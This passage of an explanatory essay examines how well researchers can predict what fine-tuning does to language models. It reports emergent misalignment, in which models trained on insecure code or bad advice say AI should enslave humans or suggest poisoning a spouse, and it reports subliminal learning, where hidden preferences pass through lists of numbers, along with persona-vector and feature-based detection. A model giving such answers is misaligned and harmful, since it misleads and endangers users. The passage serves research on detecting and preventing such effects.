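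These experiments are better evidence against the predictability claim than the surveys, because the trainers chose the cues and rewards and could still have made the wrong forecast. But the Brelands saw the same problem in one pig after another, so someone who knew pigs well could have predicted it. The trainers were missing facts about the animals, not about the training they gave. In a neural network, the corresponding facts are its architecture and its starting weights, which in fine-tuning contain what the model learned in pretraining.

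### What is known about a life and about a training run

| | A person's life | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Genes and development before birth, mostly unmeasured | Starting weights, which developers can save |
| Experience | Occasional surveys, official records and memories | Every example and its order, if developers keep them |
| Learning rule | Unknown | Known exactly, because people wrote it |
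| Reward or error signal | Known only in part | Computed at each step, so developers can record it |
| Repetition | Impossible; identical twins come closest | Possible, but very expensive for large models |
| Present state | Behaviour, answers to questions and rough measurements of the brain | Every weight, though often hard to interpret |
| Later circumstances | Mostly unknown | Partly unknown, since users bring new requests |

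Because of these differences, poor prediction of people is only weak evidence that training runs are unpredictable. The Challenge entrants had a few thousand facts about nine years of life and nothing about the following six. A developer can record every training step, and can remove some of the data and train again. Bella's story has no real counterpart in such a record, because anything that changes the weights during training is part of the run.

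A developer with a complete record of a network's training can most reliably find out what that training produces by repeating it, but this gives the result only once training is over. To predict the result beforehand, the developer also has to know how this kind of network generalises from this kind of data, much as the Brelands needed to know about pigs to predict the results of their training.

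The human evidence counts against the argument that behaviour is predictable simply because training acts on the connections that produce it. Learning acts on those connections in people too, and researchers often cannot predict the result. The case that AI is more predictable therefore depends on showing that the developer's other advantages, such as choosing the data, having a full record and being able to repeat a run, are enough to predict the behaviour in question.

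## How well have researchers predicted what a model learns from its data?

Developers can forecast one result of training very well: a model's average loss on new text of the same kind as its training data. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to a model that needs far more computation. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A common form is

loss ≈ floor + A / (number of weights)^a + B / (number of training tokens)^b

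The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose b is 0.3, so ten times as much data halves the last term. If that term adds 0.2 to the loss at 100 billion tokens, it should add 0.1 at a trillion and 0.05 at ten trillion. A developer who has trained models on the first two amounts of data can therefore forecast the loss for the third, as long as the type of data and the training method stay the same.

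An average over so many tokens hides almost everything about particular behaviours. Suppose a piece of knowledge matters for one token in a million, and training raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000046, which is far too little to notice on the curve. Two models with the same average loss can also differ in what they know and do, much as models trained with different seeds often disagreed on individual questions despite similar test scores. A low loss on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. The best-known surprises have come from fine-tuning, where models learned the narrow behaviour researchers trained for but also picked up other behaviour.

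### Training on insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each answer contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data labelled it as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model learned to write insecure code and also declared that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

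Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to the team's account in Boing Boing (2025). The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* adds that the respondents were AI safety researchers. The survey is useful because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they would have guessed a result. If anything, it was easier than real forecasting, since the respondents only had to judge outcomes that someone else had thought of.

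In a control experiment, Betley's team changed the requests in the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers still contained security flaws, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. The difference came from the requests, so someone who checked only the quality of the code would have missed it.

Later experiments found the effect with training data on many other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

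Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for its own wrong answers instead of training it to copy another system's text. A reward score contains far less information than a written answer, so the result suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to become broadly misaligned.

Researchers still disagree about how regularly emergent misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to be more severely affected, and stopping training early usually prevented the problem while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced it in all four open models they tried, which had 7 to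 27 billion weights. After training on bad medical, legal or security advice, these models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in data and measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models that have the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions but misbehave in different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and permanently, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A forecast of "misalignment" is therefore hard to check unless it specifies the model, the length of training and the test.

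### Bird names and evil numbers

Emergent misalignment is one case of what researchers call weird generalisation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment by Betley and others, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on requests for the name of a bird. The answers were 208 names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in models with downloadable weights.

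In hindsight the result makes sense, because someone who uses these names would probably be writing in the 19th century. But the data fit other conclusions just as well. The model could have learned only to use old bird names, or to talk like a historian of ornithology. The training examples alone don't determine the answers to other questions, just as the single example (1, 1) didn't determine the two-input model's answer to (1, 0).

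Training data can resemble the behaviour it produces even less. Quanta Magazine reports that Betley's team fine-tuned a model on numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi number 1488. When asked how to make money quickly, the model recommended scamming, stealing and lying. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which training on unpopular aesthetic preferences was enough to cause misalignment. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of harmful data, so a dataset that has little effect alone may matter in a mixture.

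*Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests predicting such results by imagining what sort of person would excel at the training task and asking how that person would behave in other situations. This works well for the bird names. It also explains the security class, since a helpful teacher might write flawed code for students to study. It is less helpful for the original experiment, because a careless programmer would write the same insecure code as a malicious one but would have no particular reason to want to enslave humanity. The method narrows the possibilities, but someone still has to guess which kind of person the model will resemble.

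A model's good behaviour before fine-tuning does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

### Is there a human counterpart?

It would be useful to know whether narrow training can affect people in the same way. Researchers could, for example, have volunteers practise giving bad car advice for several weeks, then ask them moral questions unrelated to cars.

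*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. The researchers measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people, along with empathy, moral reasoning and deception. They also fine-tuned language models on sets of questionnaire items, some with as few as 36 items. The models' answers also shifted on other measures, in patterns close to those of antisocial people.

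But the people surveyed received no training, so the survey shows only which traits tend to occur together in adults. A model could have learned the same associations from human writing. The match is good evidence that language models represent human character fairly realistically, but it doesn't show that practising one bad habit gives a person the others.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is even harder to predict, because a person who reads the training data finds nothing related to the behaviour. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. This happens mainly when the teacher and student start from the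 same model.

A theorem in the original 2025 paper by Cloud and others explains why the starting point matters. Consider again the model

output = a · (first input) + b · (second input)

with both weights at 0. Suppose the teacher trains on the input (1, 0) until its weights are a = 0.5 and b = 0. The student starts from the same two zeros and never sees (1, 0). It sees only that the teacher outputs 0.5 for (1, 1), and gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.25 to match. Its answer to (1, 0) is now 0.25, halfway to the teacher's answer.

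The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of input. If the student imitates the teacher on the input (p, q), its first step changes a by

rate · 0.5 · p²

A square is never negative, so a either moves toward the teacher's value or stays where it is. The general version for small steps is

(student's step) · (teacher's step) ≈ rate · (teacher's output − student's output)²

where the dot on the left is a dot product, and the squares are added up if there are several outputs. The student's step is therefore never more than 90 degrees away from the teacher's. If the teacher took a small step of gradient descent on some loss, imitating it on any inputs will tend to lower the same loss for the student, and will at least not raise it (to a first approximation).

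The argument fails if the student starts with different weights. With a = 0 and b = 1, the student's output for (1, 1) is 1, which is too high. Imitating the teacher lowers both weights by 0.25, so the student's output for (1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.25, further from the teacher's 0.5.

The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement, which doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the right way once the teacher has moved far from the start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

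The student classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit. Its training steps were almost perpendicular to the steps that would have improved its digit recognition (the average angle was about 89.6 degrees). But the angle was below 90 degrees in 78% of the steps, and the small gains added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem can persist through a full training run.

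In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to the earlier layers, which both sets of outputs share. Training on the digits changes these layers, and the changes show up in the extra outputs. Adding more extra outputs exposes more of these changes to the student.

The effect is less dependable in language models. Researchers usually fine-tune the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A higher "rank" means more added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that students picked up a preference best at intermediate ranks, and not at all when all the weights were trained.

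It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that introduced the student as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 20% when the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

The term "artifact" seems right for the animal preferences in these open models, but too strong in general. Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of their network and still saw a large effect. Some of the most reliable results with language models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company has not disclosed how that service changes the weights. The fragility is still a problem for forecasting, because two developers with the same data and the same starting model could get different outcomes.

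### Reading the data before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such results can be predicted by reading a dataset carefully. It used more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a type of bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception, clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of behaviour. The final test used only the five strongest models, and only datasets that the forecasting system had not seen.

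Leading language models were about as accurate as guessing when asked to forecast the effects of training. On yes-or-no questions where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models did no better at forecasting how training would affect their own behaviour.

The team got better results by splitting the problem. One language model wrote a report on the dataset's flaws, and another rated how strongly those flaws pushed toward each type of bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the behaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how common it was in the model before training. Given one case in which the behaviour increased and one in which it didn't, this system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Almost all of the formula's weight was on one rating,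 which measured the dataset's strongest push toward any type of bad behaviour.

We can compare this with the forecasts of children's lives in the Fragile Families Challenge. The behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22% would have an average squared error of 0.22 · 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The system's error was 0.134. On the Challenge's scale, it therefore scored about 0.22, close to the best forecasts of material hardship (0.23) and school grades (0.19). The two tasks are very different, so this doesn't mean that models are as hard to predict as people. But the forecasters here could read the training data and still failed to predict most of the variation.

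The test may also have been easier than real use. Many of the datasets contained flawed answers that the researchers had written or inserted on purpose, and each question named the behaviour to look for. The researchers measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the system to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. A system that relies on reading the data would probably also miss subliminal learning, because it would find nothing to report in a list of numbers.

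### Using the starting model

The numbers that a model's units produce as it processes text, called activations, can reveal how the model represents a dataset before anyone trains on it. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait. Kaczér and colleagues describe how to compute one for "evil":

persona vector = (average activations with an instruction to be evil) − (average activations with an instruction to be helpful)

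To score a dataset, researchers compare the activations for its answers with those for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the dataset's answers lie further along the vector, training on them will probably strengthen the trait. Suppose a model has only two units, whose average activations are (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for helpful ones. The vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first unit matters. If that unit averages 1.8 for the dataset's answers and 1.0 for the model's own, the dataset's answers are 0.8 further in the evil direction.

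Experiments that intervene in training suggest that such directions are part of the cause. Kaczér and colleagues added the evil vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning. Fitting the harmful data then required less change to the weights in that direction, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The vectors also seem to exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in a model's pretraining could still change the finished model's behaviour. However, this kind of score can only help predict traits for which someone has computed a vector, and before the bird experiment few people would have thought to check for 19th-century behaviour.

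In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a similar vector to predict which preferences would pass from teacher to student. For each of 16 animals, they measured how a model's activations changed when it was told to love the animal. They then added that change to the original model's activations, without the instruction, and recorded how often the model named the animal. Students were later more likely to acquire preferences for the animals it named more often (a correlation of 0.75 in the Qwen model). Preferences for the four animals it never named did not transfer.

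This is one of the more successful forecasts, but the researchers already knew the teacher's preference, which someone who received only the numbers would not know. The training method again mattered. Training with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, passed on the preference, but training with plain stochastic gradient descent did not.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which requests would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning, rather than whether misalignment would occur. They ran the starting model on the training data and on 822 unrelated user requests, and measured how far each request's activations were from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the requests closest to the training data tended to get the most evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations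 of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

That figure overstates how well the method would do for a single request. The team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported each model's correlation at the layer where it was highest. It also kept only requests that could plausibly get an evil answer. Still, the pattern held across many layers and models, which is good evidence that the spread of misalignment isn't random.

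Li, Dai and colleagues also rewrote training data as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average, so the format of a dataset can matter as much as its subject. They reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona, partly because models that were only instructed to be evil did not show the same pattern of distance. This evidence counts against a complete change of character, but a persona could still become active to different degrees on different requests. In that case, distance and persona vectors would both have some predictive value.

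### Putting the examples in the prompt

One way to predict the effects of fine-tuning is to put some of the training examples in the original model's prompt and see how it answers new questions. This takes very little compute. The prompted model and the fine-tuned model often give similar answers to questions much like the examples, but their answers often differ on unfamiliar questions. In particular, prompting with examples usually fails to reproduce emergent misalignment. There are exceptions, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how they depend on the way the examples are presented, such as whether they look like a pattern to continue or a document to assess.

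Some researchers have therefore trained a model to make the forecast. They fine-tuned copies of the model on bad advice in each of 100 areas, such as careers and finance. They then trained the original model to predict, from a few examples, what a fine-tuned copy would say about a different area. A model with 4 billion weights predicted better than the same model without this training, and better than forecasts that ignored which dataset a copy had trained on, but one with 0.5 billion weights did worse than those forecasts.

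These cases were fairly easy, because anyone who has seen that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others can guess the rest. The researchers wanted to include results that nobody would expect, but could not reproduce any in models with up to 14 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the method would have worked on them.

### Looking inside the trained model

The clearest signals have come from models after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned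 models made such answers less frequent.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also gave an early warning when they mixed good and bad data, as it was clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Their tests first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for insecure code.

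This is useful for catching problems before release, but it is a forecast only in a limited sense because developers have to train the model first. Wang and colleagues also knew which problem they were looking for, and chose their features by checking which ones changed the misaligned behaviour. They caution that finding an unknown problem could be harder.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models and tried to trace their origin. In the most extreme case, adding a single feature made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had. Since the developers haven't published these models' pretraining data, the team searched a million documents from an open collection of web text for those that activated the features most. They found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

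Training on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, so their content alone was not enough. But when the team had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers, training on those did change the models' behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style, so either could be responsible. It does show that documents a model associates with a behaviour do not necessarily cause that behaviour when used as training data.

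### What each forecast required

| What the forecaster needed | What it forecast | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and computation, and results from smaller models | Average loss | Very well, if the data and method stay the same |
| A description of the experiment | Effects of training on insecure code | Researchers found the real results highly surprising |
| Mainly the dataset, and results from other models (Chen, Lee and colleagues) | Whether a named bad behaviour will increase | Ranked about 80% of pairs correctly |
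| The dataset and the starting model (Li, Dai and colleagues) | Which requests will get evil answers | Correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness, for groups of requests |
| The teacher's preference and the starting model (Blank and colleagues) | Which preferences a student will acquire | Correlation of 0.75 for 16 animals |
| Examples from the data and a starting model trained to forecast | The model's own answers after fine-tuning | Better than simple forecasts at 4 billion weights, but not at 0.5 billion |
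| The trained model (Wang and colleagues) | Misalignment that tests may not yet detect | Separated all the models in the study correctly |

These results do not show how often training produces something unexpected. Researchers have a reason to publish a surprising result, while the thousands of developers who fine-tune models every day mostly have no reason to report that a model did what they wanted. To estimate how common surprises are, researchers would have to choose datasets without knowing their effects, record forecasts before training, and test the models for behaviour the forecasts did not mention.
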